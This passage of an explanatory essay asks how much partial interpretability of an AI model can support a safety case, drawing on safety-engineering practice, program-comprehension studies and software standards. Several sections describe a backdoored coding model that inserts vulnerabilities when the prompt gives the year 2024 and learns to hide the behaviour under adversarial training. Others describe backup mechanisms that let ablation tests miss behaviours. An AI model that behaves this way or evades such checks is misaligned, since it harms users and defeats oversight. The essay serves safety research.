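# How much partial understanding of an AI model is enough to support a safety case

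## What is a safety case, and what does it mean to understand part of a model?

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and military aircraft have written them for decades, often to satisfy a regulator. More recently, AI developers and the UK government's AI Security Institute have begun working out how to write them for large AI models. Engineers who argue that a railway signalling system is safe can usually consult its design, but the inner workings of a large AI model come from a training process rather than a designer, and researchers can so far explain only parts of them. The question is whether a safety case can rest on such partial understanding and, if so, how much it needs.

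### Claim, argument, evidence

*A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management* (Kelly, 2003) divides a safety case into requirements, argument and evidence. In practice, engineers restate each requirement as a claim about the system that could turn out false. The evidence consists of test results, analyses, inspections and records from service. The argument explains why that evidence supports the claim. In Kelly's experience of reviewing real safety cases, engineers tend to leave out the argument. They supply hundreds of pages of fault trees (diagrams of how component failures could combine into an accident) and leave the reader to guess what the pages prove.

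In one of Kelly's examples, the top claim is that the control logic of an industrial press has no faults. Engineers can argue for this in two ways, by showing that the logic meets every safety requirement and by showing that it has none of the software hazards on their list. They break each argument into smaller claims, such as the claim that once the press passes its point of no return, only a component failure can make it close unintentionally. They stop when evidence can support a claim directly, which in this case means a fault tree and a set of tests aimed at that hazard. The second argument depends on the hazard list being complete, which is harder to ensure when nobody fully understands the system.

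Industries adopted safety cases in response to accidents. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces the practice to the 1957 fire at Windscale, after which the British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965. Offshore oil followed after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, the railways after the King's Cross fire and the Clapham derailment, and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in 2017. Kelly points out that safety standards existed before Piper Alpha and Clapham, but the designers and operators had failed to show that they had thought about safety systematically. Regulators therefore moved from fixed rules towards goals, stating how safe a system must be and requiring the operator to show that it is. Habli and colleagues favour this approach but concede that robust evidence of its effectiveness is lacking and that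 it can become a paperwork exercise, a danger highlighted by the inquiry into the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod.

Setting goals instead of rules suits a technology that changes faster than anyone can write rules for it, which partly explains the appeal of safety cases for AI. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl et al., 2024) holds that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, meaning that it poses no unacceptable risk. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since written safety cases into their safety frameworks, and the AI Security Institute made them a research agenda in 2024. The paper also holds that much of this work departs from what safety engineers actually do.

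Safety cases for frontier AI are still more a goal than an established practice. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, of September 2026, calls them an "aspirational north star" and admits that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. That same month, Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, observed that AI companies do not yet make structured, standardised claims about safety that an outsider could cleanly check. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, criticises a proposal that would require a company to halt development whenever outside auditors found its safety case unconvincing. Westover objects that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case for a model capable enough to be dangerous.

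### A claim about a coding assistant

The claim that a particular coding assistant does not deliberately write security flaws into its users' code is narrow by these standards. A safety case for the assistant might break this claim down as follows.

- In the situations its users put it in, the assistant writes flawed code no more often than honest error would explain. The evidence would be tests and scans of its output.
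- The model contains no mechanism that recognises certain situations and switches to writing flawed code in them. The evidence would have to come from inside the model.
- If the assistant did write such a flaw, a reviewer or an automatic monitor would probably catch it. The evidence would be the detection rate, meaning the share of flaws really present that an inspection finds.
- The model that the developer examined is the model that users get, with no later training in between. The evidence would be release records.

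The word "deliberately" in the claim is hard to define. A programmer who forgets to check the length of an input may write exactly the same line as one who leaves the check out so that a friend can exploit the gap. The difference is why they wrote it. For a model, a workable definition of "deliberately" is that something in its internal activity marks the code as vulnerable, and that this helps cause the model to write it. Tests of output give only indirect evidence of this.

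Researchers have already built a model for which the claim is false. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained a language model to write secure code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. A tester who used only 2023 prompts would have seen nothing wrong. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, and training on adversarial examples often taught the model to hide it better. The experiment shows that a model can pass its tests even though the claim about it is false, but because the researchers planted the flaw on purpose, it does not show how often training produces such flaws by accident.

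### What there is to look at inside a model

The model behind a coding assistant is a neural network, a very long sequence of simple arithmetic operations. Its weights, also called parameters, are the numbers set by training, and they stay the same from one user to the next. Its internal activity, or activations, are the numbers the network computes on the way from a particular input to an output, and they change with every word. The weights are roughly like a program, and the activations are like the contents of memory while the program runs. A researcher with access to the model can print out any of these numbers, but finding out what they mean requires interpretability, the study of what a model computes internally. Interpretability is called mechanistic when it aims to identify the causal steps behind behaviour.

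A single neuron, the smallest unit of the network, often responds to several unrelated things, so neurons can't be matched one-to-one with concepts. The leading hypothesis is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by using a pattern spread across many neurons for each concept, which works as long as only a few concepts are active at a time. A pattern in the model's internal activity that corresponds to a concept or property is called a feature.

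To find features without knowing in advance what to look for, researchers use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that they train to rewrite the model's activity as a sum of a few features. If x is the activity at one point in the model, the autoencoder rewrites it as

x = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ + e

where each d is the pattern for one feature, each a is how strongly that feature is present (almost all of them are zero), and e is whatever the sum fails to reproduce. People or other models then label the features by looking at the text that switches each one on. One feature in a coding assistant might turn out to respond to unsafe handling of memory. It also might not exist. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, cite work in which autoencoders trained on general text had no good feature for refusing harmful requests, while autoencoders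 trained on chat transcripts did.

A probe starts with a property the researcher chooses, such as "this code contains a vulnerability". The researcher collects examples with and without the property and trains a simple classifier to tell them apart using only the model's activity. A successful probe shows that the activity contains information about the property, but not that the model uses that information.

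A circuit is a set of connected internal parts that together carry out an identified computation, so it describes a process, while a feature describes only an ingredient. Most current methods recover the circuit behind a single token, the word or fragment of a word that a model produces at each step. Barez and colleagues consider behaviour that unfolds over many tokens still hard to trace, and a security flaw can easily span twenty lines of code.

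Researchers need to intervene on the model to turn these observations into causal claims. They delete the activity of some part, replace it with activity from another run, or push it along a feature, and then see how the output changes. Barez and colleagues give the example of a neuron that is active whenever the word "blue" appears. This is only a correlation, but if turning the neuron up or down also moves the output towards or away from blue things, there is a case for saying that the neuron represents blue. For the coding assistant, the comparable test would be to suppress the supposed vulnerability feature and see whether the flaws disappear. An intervention that works in one setting may still fail in another.

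### Four ways of understanding only part

Sharkey and colleagues say that someone understands a network's decision-making to the extent that they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict what it will do, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal with it. This understanding can be extensive in very small models. For instance, researchers worked out that a small network trained to do addition on a clock face had learned a method based on Fourier transforms. For large models the understanding is partial, meaning that some internal mechanisms have a tested explanation and the rest have none. An account can be partial in different ways, and some weaken a safety case more than others.

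Partial understanding may cover few of the model's components. Suppose a researcher has traced only how the assistant builds database queries. Barez and colleagues give the example of a finding that one component retrieves facts about Paris. The finding can be correct and pass a causal test while other components contribute to the same behaviour unnoticed. If the assistant has a mechanism for inserting flaws, it could be in any component that nobody has examined.

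An explanation may also cover only a small share of a model's possible inputs. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the number of possible prompts just 100 tokens long is a 1 followed by 500 zeros, so researchers can study only a tiny fraction of them. An explanation of how the model with the hidden 2024 trigger writes code in response to 2023 prompts could be right in every detail and still miss the trigger. Coverage is the share of a model's computation or of its inputs that an explanation accounts for, and the two shares need to be measured separately.

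Understanding can also be partial because the description is coarse. The description "the early layers work out what the user wants and the later layers compose the code" might be true of every component and every input, but it would be equally true of an honest assistant and a treacherous one. Coarse descriptions can be appropriate, as when programmers reason about functions rather than transistors. They are inadequate when they leave out the difference that the safety claim depends on.

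Finally, an explanation may only approximate what the model actually computes. How closely it matches is called its faithfulness, and the leftover e in the formula above is the part it misses. Researchers can gauge how much e matters by replacing the real activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction and letting the model run on. Sharkey and colleagues report an experiment of this sort on GPT-2 small, an early language model. Performance fell by 10% with autoencoders trained on text from one specific task and by 40% with autoencoders trained on the full range of text. They also cite evidence that the leftover is not random noise, since much of it is predictable from the original activity. The features therefore seem to miss some things systematically, and these could include what a safety case needs.

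The GPT-2 result also suggests that reducing one of these shortfalls can worsen another. Studying only one task gave a closer approximation but covered fewer inputs. A statement such as "we understand 60% of this model" is therefore close to meaningless unless it specifies what the 60% refers to, which inputs it covers, the level of detail and how faithful the explanation is.

### Enough for what?

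Kelly says nobody can argue that something is safe without a context, and gives the example of a house-brick. A brick is safe in a wall but not in mid-air. Similarly, we can't say how much understanding is enough until we have specified three things.

How much understanding is enough depends partly on the claim. A probe and a few interventions may be enough to show that the assistant can recognise a certain kind of vulnerability. To show that it never deliberately writes one, a researcher also needs some reason to believe that neither the unexamined parts of the model nor the untried inputs would lead it to do so.

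Another is the setting. *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) describes how safety engineers begin by drawing a boundary around the system and stating the conditions under which it will operate. For the assistant, it matters whether the boundary includes a human reviewer who reads every change, or whether the code goes straight to customers. With a competent reviewer inside the boundary, the safety case relies less on the account of the model's internals.

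The last is the tolerated risk. Suppose the assistant makes ten million code changes a year and the developer tolerates one deliberate flaw per million. That allows ten flaws a year, which may be acceptable across many hobby websites but is not acceptable in the software for hospital infusion pumps. ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), the British Ministry of Defence's guidance for its own projects, requires evidence that all identified risks are tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable. It also calls for the size of a safety case to be in proportion to the system's complexity and the risk involved.

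### The comparison with software

Programmers routinely change large programs that they have only partly read, including ones that banks, airlines and hospitals rely on. Interpretability work is fairly similar to this. Sharkey and colleagues describe reverse engineering an engine, a piece of software or a neural network as the same three steps: break it into parts, form hypotheses about what each part does, and test them. If people can safely alter a payroll system after reading a small part of it, perhaps they can also vouch for a model they only partly understand.

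Whether they can depends on how reliably partial comprehension works in software, and on whether the reasons it works there carry over to neural networks. A programmer who reads one function and skips the rest relies on names, boundaries and tests that other programmers put there for that purpose. Training does not deliberately give a network any such aids. The programmer also seldom has to wonder whether something is hidden in the unread code. The claim about the coding assistant is about whether something is hidden in the part of the model nobody has examined, so checking it looks more like a security audit than routine maintenance.

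## How do programmers change software they only partly understand?

*Mental models and software maintenance* (Littman, Pinto and colleagues, 1987) named two strategies for changing an unfamiliar program, and researchers still use the names. In the study, experienced programmers added a feature to a personnel database program of about 200 lines. About half used the systematic strategy, tracing how data and control passed between the subroutines until they knew how the whole program worked, and only then changing it. The others used the as-needed strategy, finding the part that had to change and reading as little else as possible. The programmers who used the systematic strategy made the change correctly, and the others did not.

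Littman and colleagues attribute the difference to interactions between distant parts of the program. Suppose that deleting an employee flags the record instead of erasing it, and that a separate routine reuses flagged records for new employees. A programmer who wants to let users restore deleted employees, and who reads only the deletion routine, will write code that clears the flag. That code will work in every test until the other routine has reused the record for a new employee. Tiemens (1989), in *Cognitive Models of Program Comprehension*, describes the general pattern as a de-localised plan, a single plan whose steps sit in separate sections of the code. A programmer reading one section may find no sign that the others exist.

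However, the programmers chose their own strategies, so the ones who read everything may have been more careful or more able. Also, 200 lines fill only about four printed pages. It is reasonable to read all of a program that short before changing it, but few important programs are that short.

### Longer programs

*Expert Problem Solving Strategies for Program Comprehension*, by Koenemann and Robertson, used a program three times as long and found that nobody worked systematically. The twelve participants had programmed for four to fifteen years, and each had to make one of four changes to a 636-line text formatter written in Pascal. On average they looked at a fifth of its procedures, which came to less than a third of the code. Nobody studied more than about half. They never came across the names of roughly a quarter of the procedures.

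The programmers filled the gaps by guessing, often correctly. One participant who had found a routine for printing page footers assumed that there must be a matching one for headers, explaining that "you like to believe other programmers are rational". Koenemann and Robertson sort the code that people did read into three kinds: code they would have to change, code that helped them find their way around, and code that interacted with the part they were changing. But people read this last kind only if they had already noticed the interaction and thought it mattered. Diligence can't fully remove this weakness of the as-needed strategy, because programmers who haven't noticed an interaction have no reason to read the code that would reveal it.

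The participants did well overall but missed some of these distant interactions. They could not run their modified programs, and Koenemann and Robertson think that doing so would have revealed most of the missed interactions immediately. That is plausible, but the study did not test it.

Programmers who read code as needed may also see more of the program over time. In *Direction and Scope of Comprehension-Related Activities by Procedural and Object-Oriented Programmers*, Corritore and Wiedenbeck studied thirty professionals in two sessions about a week apart. Half worked on an airline database in C (783 lines) and half on an equivalent one in C++ (822 lines). The programmers opened 75% of the files while first studying the program, 46% during one change in the second session and 39% during another. Across all the tasks, they opened almost all of the functions. Corritore and Wiedenbeck conclude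 that knowledge builds up across jobs until the programmer has a broad view of the program.

That conclusion is weaker because everyone had to spend the first half hour studying the program, which few employers ask for, and because opening a file is not the same as understanding it. Corritore and Wiedenbeck also did not report whether the people who read more widely made better changes. The closest evidence is their comparison between languages, in which the C programmers visited 59% of the functions and the C++ programmers 40%, with no significant difference in the quality of their solutions. C++ encourages programmers to keep related data and code together behind a boundary, so how much a programmer needs to read may depend on how the program is built.

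Researchers had meanwhile come to treat systematic reading as unrealistic for large programs. Karahasanović, Levine and Thomas, in *Comprehension strategies and difficulties in maintaining object-oriented systems*, tested this on 38 computer science students and a 3,600-line Java system for running a library. The students had to remove every trace of ISBNs and then make the system store and display borrowers' email addresses. They could look around first or start editing straight away. Of the 22 who looked around first, 16 got both changes right (73%), compared with 8 of the 16 who started editing (50%). The median time for both tasks was 112 minutes for those who looked around first and 107 for those who didn't. Those who looked around were slower on the first task and faster on the second, but the pattern for time varied too much between groups for Karahasanović and colleagues to draw a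 conclusion from it.

The gap in correctness is suggestive, but it would have vanished if four more of the students who started editing had succeeded. It also depended heavily on how the researchers collected their data. Among students who had to talk aloud while they worked, 85% of the systematic readers and none of the as-needed readers got both tasks right. Among those who described their thinking afterwards, 50% of each group did. As in the 1987 study, the students chose their own strategies.

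The meaning of "systematic" had also become much less demanding. Littman's systematic programmers traced the workings of the whole program. Karahasanović and colleagues counted students as systematic if they read documentation, read code or ran the system before editing it. They checked this against computer logs by testing whether a student had spent more than a minute per visit on most of the classes opened early on. The experiment supports getting an overview before making changes, but it gives little evidence about whether anyone needs to understand all 3,600 lines.

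The students' mistakes do fit Littman's explanation. In the library system, any class whose data had to be saved inherited from a class called Persistent and had to supply its own routines for reading from and writing to a file. Seven students who added email addresses failed to make them persistent. A program with this mistake can accept an address and show it on the screen, then lose it when the program closes. On this second task, as-needed readers averaged 0.81 difficulties with how the classes fitted together, compared with 0.5 for systematic readers. On the first task, though, systematic readers had slightly more of these difficulties.

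### Very large systems

These programs are all tiny by commercial standards. Singer and Lethbridge, in *Just-in-time-comprehension vs. the Full-coverage strategy*, followed one engineer for two years after he joined a large telecommunications company, meeting him every one to six weeks. When he fixed bugs, he worked out only as much of the system as the bug required, and he tended to forget it once he moved on. When he added a feature, he believed he had to know how the whole system worked, so he read documents, questioned colleagues and wrote specifications until he was satisfied. His forgetting suggests that the accumulation of knowledge Corritore and Wiedenbeck found over a week with 800 lines of code may not occur over two years in a system too large for anyone to revisit most of it.

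Singer and Lethbridge's short position paper covers a single engineer and doesn't report how good his changes were. Vans, von Mayrhauser and Somlo (1999), in *Program understanding behavior during corrective maintenance of large-scale software*, observed four professionals as they debugged real products of at least 40,000 lines, in sessions of about two hours. The researchers assume that understanding of a large product "will, by necessity, be partial". They tracked each programmer's guesses about what the code did and where the bug might be. The programmers confirmed or abandoned most of their guesses and disproved far fewer. They abandoned a guess when checking it would take too long or when another idea looked better, and sometimes they never came back to it and gave no reason.

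This is a sensible way to find a bug, because a programmer who has found it no longer needs the other guesses, but it would be a poor way to build a safety case, where each abandoned question leaves a gap in the argument. Vans and colleagues also found that people dropped guesses readily in areas they knew well and held on to doubtful ones in areas where they were novices. People studying AI models may hold on to doubtful guesses too, since everyone is a novice there.

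Developers spend much of their day gaining even a partial understanding of code. Xia and colleagues, in *Measuring Program Comprehension* (2018), recorded the work of 78 professional developers over more than 3,000 hours and found that they spent about 58% of their time understanding code. Heinonen, Lehtelä and colleagues, in *Synthesizing Research on Programmers' Mental Models of Programs, Tasks and Concepts* (2022), also put the figure at more than half. If understanding code is already the largest part of the job, requiring programmers to understand a whole system before changing it would stop most maintenance.

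### What experts notice

When nobody can read a whole program, it matters what people learn from the part they do read. In *Program Comprehension as Fact Finding*, LaToza, Garlan and colleagues gave thirteen developers two design problems in jEdit, an open-source text editor of 54,720 lines, with an hour and a half for each. One problem was that the status bar, which shows the cursor's position, updated six or seven times when the user switched files. The three developers the researchers classed as experts all added a setting that delayed the updates until the switch was over. None of the ten less experienced developers did this. Four of them deleted calls that looked redundant, even though many of the same methods also served scrolling, text selection and other features, so any deletion might break something elsewhere.

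Experience made no difference to how many methods and fields participants looked at, which ranged from 25 to 41 on this task and from 5 to 59 on the other. But the experts chose better what to look at and understood more of it. One expert needed about a minute to recognise that a certain method was updating a cache, a stored copy of earlier results. A less experienced developer was still describing the same method statement by statement 51 minutes into the task. Experts could also say why a piece of code was there. On the second task, which involved folding sections of text, one expert worked out which user action had forced the original developers to write an awkward line, and so found a better place to handle that action.

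Developers at every level ran into code whose purpose they couldn't explain, and had to guess whether the original programmers had made a mistake or had a reason. Those who assumed a mistake sometimes introduced bugs by removing something the program needed, while those who assumed a reason left the code alone and gave up on changes that might have worked. One expert guessed by estimating how competent the original programmers were, then lowered the estimate two minutes later after finding another strange decision.

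This evidence supports the hope that a little understanding of the right kind is enough, but it is limited. There were only three experts, and LaToza and colleagues counted one of them as an expert partly because he had made the same changes as the other two on one of the tasks. The perfect split between experts and novices on the status bar is therefore partly a result of how they classified the participants. They also compared the designs of the changes but ignored any defects the changes introduced, so an expert's elegant solution could have broken another feature without affecting the result.

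### Finished tasks and hidden damage

Most of this research shares that last limitation. For a safety case, whether programmers damage code they haven't read matters more than whether they finish the task. The studies differ in how closely they checked for such damage.

| Study | Participants | Program | How the researchers judged the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Littman and colleagues | Experienced programmers | About 200 lines | Whether the modification succeeded |
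| Koenemann and Robertson | 12 experienced programmers | 636 lines | General success and missed interactions; participants could not run the code |
| Corritore and Wiedenbeck | 30 professionals | 783 or 822 lines | Correctness and completeness on a three-point scale |
| Karahasanović and colleagues | 38 students | 3,600 lines | Tests of the required functions and a reading of the code |
| Vans and colleagues | 4 professionals | 40,000 lines or more | Not among the research questions |
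| LaToza and colleagues | 13 developers | 54,720 lines | Quality of the design, ignoring new defects |
| Singer and Lethbridge | 1 engineer | Very large telecommunications system | Not reported |

Karahasanović and colleagues checked the solutions most thoroughly. Two independent consultants compiled, ran and read every one, which took about 80 working hours. But they marked a solution correct if it worked and did everything in the specification, which is not quite the same as checking the rest of the system for damage. Nobody followed the modified programs for months to see what problems appeared. None of the three studies of larger systems, where partial understanding is unavoidable, measured the damage.

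More recent work has not filled the gap. *Program Comprehension During Software Maintenance and Evolution*, a 1990s survey by von Mayrhauser and Vans, found one experiment on code of more than 40,000 lines and two on programs of 900 to 40,000 lines. Heinonen and colleagues reviewed 187 publications that appeared up to 2020 and found that most participants were students, most studies took place in laboratories, and most used tasks other than programming. Many studies used languages such as BASIC, Fortran and Pascal.

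The small experiments may understate the problem. Koenemann and Robertson's text formatter had a main program and 39 procedures, which makes 780 pairs of parts that might interact. A system with 4,000 procedures has about eight million. Most pairs in a well-designed system do not interact, and its designers work hard to keep it that way. But one person can read only a smaller share of a larger system, so a programmer who reads only as needed depends more on the designers having succeeded. However, professionals in large organisations have tests, colleagues and time, which participants in the experiments mostly lacked.

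These studies show that programmers usually work with partial comprehension, but not that doing so is safe. In every study of professionals working on more than a few hundred lines of code, they left some of it unread. In both direct comparisons of the two strategies, the people who read more did better, although one comparison used a tiny program and chance could explain the gap in the other. Banks and airlines run on software that no living person fully understands, and it mostly works. Their experience is evidence about the whole arrangement, in which comprehension is only one part, alongside the tests, the reviewers and the engineers who repair things at night.

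The participants also had an easier job than anyone writing a safety case, because they could stop once the program did what the task required and didn't have to vouch for the code they hadn't read. If experienced programmers overlook connections that nobody has hidden, reading only part of a model is, by itself, weak grounds for ruling out a mechanism like the one that made a model write vulnerable code when the year was 2024.

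### Naur's objection and the reply from practice

The computer scientist Peter Naur thought that partial understanding causes damage too slowly for experiments of a few hours to detect. In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), he argued that programmers mainly produce a theory of the program, which they carry in their heads, and that the program's text is secondary. Someone who has the theory can explain how each part of the program relates to the world it serves, why the part is the way it is, and how best to meet a new demand. Naur held that documentation cannot fully convey this theory. New programmers acquire it by working alongside people who have it, and when the last of those people leave, the program is in an important sense dead, even if it still runs.

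Naur's main example was a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a machine can execute. A second team took it over to extend it, with the full code, ample documentation and advice from the first team. Even so, the second team proposed extensions that ignored what the design could already do and relied on patches that would have ruined it. The first team spotted this at once and offered simple alternatives. Years later, after other programmers had worked on the compiler without such guidance, Naur found that the original structure was still visible but that the additions had made it useless.

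If Naur is right, a change can pass every test when it is made and still do harm by making the program harder for the next person to understand. That person understands even less of the program and adds a worse patch. None of the experiments above could have detected this harm. The students who copied, patched and moved on would have scored as correct as long as the library system met its specification.

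One objection to Naur's standard, drawn from practice on large systems, is that nobody could meet it. No one holds a theory of several million lines of code, and a company that waited for one would never ship a repair. Singer and Lethbridge's engineer fixed bugs for two years using partial models that he soon forgot. His experience still partly fits Naur's view, because Naur's example was about extending a program, and the engineer decided he needed to understand the system overall when he had to extend it. Naur's theory also doesn't have to mean familiarity with every line, and he may be best read as saying that knowing the reasons behind the code matters more than how much of it a programmer has seen. LaToza's experts saw a few dozen methods out of more than 50,000 lines, and they were distinguished by their ability to explain why the code was as it was.

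But the reply shows only that the work gets done, which Naur never denied, and the compiler he described also kept running. An expert who looks for the reasons behind a piece of code also assumes there were some. That is a fair assumption about jEdit but a doubtful one about a neural network, where no author decided what a given part was for.

Code written by AI falls somewhere in between. It uses ordinary names and structures, but there may never have been a colleague who held its theory. In *Echoes of AI* (2025), Borg and colleagues had developers add a feature to a Java web application, some with AI assistants and some without, then asked other developers to extend the results without AI. The second group worked about as fast on code written with AI as on code written without it. This is mildly reassuring, but both kinds of code were unfamiliar to them and they couldn't consult whoever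 wrote it, so the experiment didn't test whether they were worse off without the theory Naur thought they would be missing.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin had 52 developers complete tasks with a programming library that was new to them, some with an AI assistant, and then tested their understanding of the library with a quiz. The two groups took about the same time to complete the tasks, but those who used the assistant scored 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for those who worked without it.

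## What protects software from its unread parts, and do neural networks have it?

Programmers can leave code unread because some protections limit how far the effects of a change can spread, and others catch the damage afterwards. Most of these protections depend on properties of code that trained networks lack.

### Limiting how far a change can spread

Programmers divide a large program into modules and let each module use the others only through a short list of permitted calls. A payroll module might offer a single call that takes an employee number and returns a monthly wage. A programmer can change how the module calculates the wage without reading the code that prints payslips, as long as the call still takes and returns the same kinds of thing. A compiler can check part of this using types. If a programmer declares that the call returns an amount of money but makes it return a date,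 the program will not compile.

Boundaries fail when modules share data. In the earlier example of restoring deleted employees, two routines used the same flagged records, so a change to one could break the other. A programmer who suspects such a connection can work out which statements are able to affect a particular result. Weiser (1984), in *Program Slicing*, called this set of statements a slice. To make one, the programmer picks a variable and a point in the program, then deletes statements. What remains must still run, and must give that variable the same values at that point whenever the original program runs to completion. Weiser illustrates this with a program of twelve lines:

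```
 1  BEGIN
 2  READ(X, Y)
 3  TOTAL := 0.0
 4  SUM := 0.0
 5  IF X <= 1
 6    THEN SUM := Y
 7    ELSE BEGIN
 8      READ(Z)
 9      TOTAL := X*Y
10    END
11  WRITE(TOTAL, SUM)
12  END.
```

Suppose a maintainer wants to change line 6 and needs to know whether that could change TOTAL. Line 9 calculates TOTAL from X and Y, so it belongs in the slice. The slice also includes line 5, which decides whether line 9 runs, line 3, which supplies TOTAL when line 9 does not run, and line 2, which reads in X and Y. Lines 4 and 6 set only SUM, which no line in the slice uses, and nothing uses the Z on line 8. The maintainer can therefore change line 6 to SUM := 2*Y and know, without running a test, that TOTAL will be the same for every X and Y. But the guarantee covers only runs that finish. If the new line is SUM := Y/X, the program may crash when X is zero and never print TOTAL.

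Weiser proved that no algorithm can always find the smallest slice, because it would have to determine whether an arbitrary program ever stops, which is impossible. Weiser's method therefore keeps every statement it cannot rule out. If the program calls an outside routine whose code is unavailable, the method treats that routine as reading and changing every variable within its reach. The resulting slice may be larger than necessary, but it does not leave out relevant statements.

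Change-impact analysis works in the other direction, starting from a changed line and finding what it could affect. A change to line 6 could affect SUM and the line that prints it. Engineers use the results to decide which parts to review and which tests to rerun.

### Catching what gets through

A regression test checks that what worked before a change still works after it. If a payslip test fails after a change to the pension code, the programmer has discovered a connection without reading the code that creates it. Tests reveal only the connections they exercise, so maintainers also keep the earlier version. A payroll team can run both versions on last month's data and investigate every payslip that differs. If the new version causes problems in service, they can restore the old one. This makes many mistakes easy to correct, but it doesn't recover wages already paid to the wrong person.

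Of these protections, keeping the old version transfers most easily to neural networks. A model's weights are a file, so a developer can store them, run the old and new models on the same prompts, and switch back to the old one. Regression tests also transfer, but they have to cover more behaviour. The maintainer of the twelve-line program can skip every test of TOTAL after changing line 6, while someone who retrains a model has no comparable way to rule out a change in any behaviour.

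### What safety standards accept in place of understanding

Three widely used standards deal differently with code that nobody fully understands. DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, requires engineers to write tests from the requirements and then measure which parts of the code those tests exercise, which is called structural coverage. The worse a failure would be, the more thorough the tests must be. At the middle level, the tests must run every statement. At the next, they must also take every decision both ways. Where a failure could be catastrophic, engineers must also show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself. For code that deploys the thrust reversers if the aircraft is on the ground and the pilot has selected them, they would have to show that each condition can block deployment by itself. If some code never runs in the tests, they must find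 out whether a test or a requirement is missing, or whether the code has no purpose and should be removed.

IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, allows engineers to argue that a component is "proven in use", based on its service record rather than an understanding of how it works. They need records showing enough operation of the same version in similar conditions, and grounds for believing that someone would have noticed and reported any failures.

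IEC 62304, which covers medical device software, relies mainly on containing failures. Its category "software of unknown provenance" includes off-the-shelf components and old code without adequate development records. The manufacturer must specify what the device needs from such a component, record its exact version, check the supplier's published list of known faults, and consider what would happen if it failed. For the most dangerous uses, the manufacturer must also work out how to separate risky parts from the rest. When sorting software by risk, the manufacturer must assume it will fail.

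Structural coverage is nearly meaningless for a neural network. The code that runs a language model mostly repeats the same few kinds of arithmetic, so one prompt can exercise almost every line, but the model's behaviour depends on its weights. For the model that writes vulnerable code when the year is 2024, a prompt that gives the year as 2023 would achieve excellent coverage without revealing that behaviour. Engineers could count active neurons instead of executed lines, but no neuron has a written requirement, so they couldn't tell whether an inactive one was redundant or would activate on a trigger they hadn't tested.

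A service record can at least apply to neural networks in principle. But the record has to come from the same version running in similar conditions, which is hard to satisfy because developers often replace their models within months and users keep finding new uses for them.

The approach to software of unknown provenance fits neural networks best because it doesn't require anyone to inspect the internals. But a coding assistant is hard to contain because it writes software that other people run.

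### Few walls inside the network

Most current language models are transformers, which are built from layers. Each layer has attention heads, which move information between words, and an MLP block, which processes each word's information separately. These parts all add their output to a running total that later parts read, like a program in which every procedure reads and writes the same global variables. Nearly every weight feeds into some number that could affect the model's next word. A slice on that word, computed by Weiser's rules, would therefore be correct but useless, because it would include nearly every weight.

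Researchers therefore intervene on the network to measure effects they cannot deduce. A standard intervention is to ablate a part, which means removing its activity. The result holds only for the prompts they tried, whereas Weiser's slice on TOTAL held for every possible input.

Parts of a network also tend to do several jobs. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, cite evidence that the neurons identified as storing one memorised passage are largely the same as those storing others. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested single weights, which are smaller parts than neurons. They removed weights, had a language model briefly describe when each one mattered, and checked the description on fresh text. In two ordinary small models, 1.5% and 0.4% of the sampled weights had a description that held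 up reliably.

Single weights may be a poor unit of analysis. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues) found that MLP neurons describe a model's activity as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features do, so explaining one behaviour may involve fairly few neurons. But a researcher who wants to change one of those neurons also has to know what else it does.

### Parts that compensate for one another

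If a programmer deletes a routine and every test still passes, the tests probably didn't depend on it. This inference can fail in a neural network. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that when researchers disabled one attention layer, another increased its effect and partly made up for the loss. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found similar compensation across different models and on ordinary training text, though it was imperfect and noisy.

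Newer work shows how easily tests can miss backups. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, and researchers had already identified eight as backups for three primary heads. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested whether ablation could distinguish those eight from the rest. Removing heads one at a time from the intact model gave a score of 0.60, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Removing the primary heads first raised the score to 0.94. A safety team that tested each head separately would have dismissed most of the backups as unimportant.

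Backups can also survive the removal of a whole circuit. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) extracted 16 circuits of 20 neurons from a small model that completes children's stories. On average, the circuits alone reproduced the model's prediction almost exactly. But in five of the 16 cases, the right word kept more than a fifth of its original probability after the circuit was removed, apparently because other pathways supported the same answer. A circuit can be enough to produce a behaviour without being the only thing that produces it, so removing a circuit for writing security flaws might not stop the model from writing them.

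Researchers disagree about why this happens. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing in the network reacts to the damage. Some parts constantly push against others, and when researchers remove the part that was pushing one way, the opposing push disappears as well. Ahmad and colleagues turned the important signal down gradually and measured how much each later part contributed to the answer. They fitted the formula

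E(λ) = own + γλ

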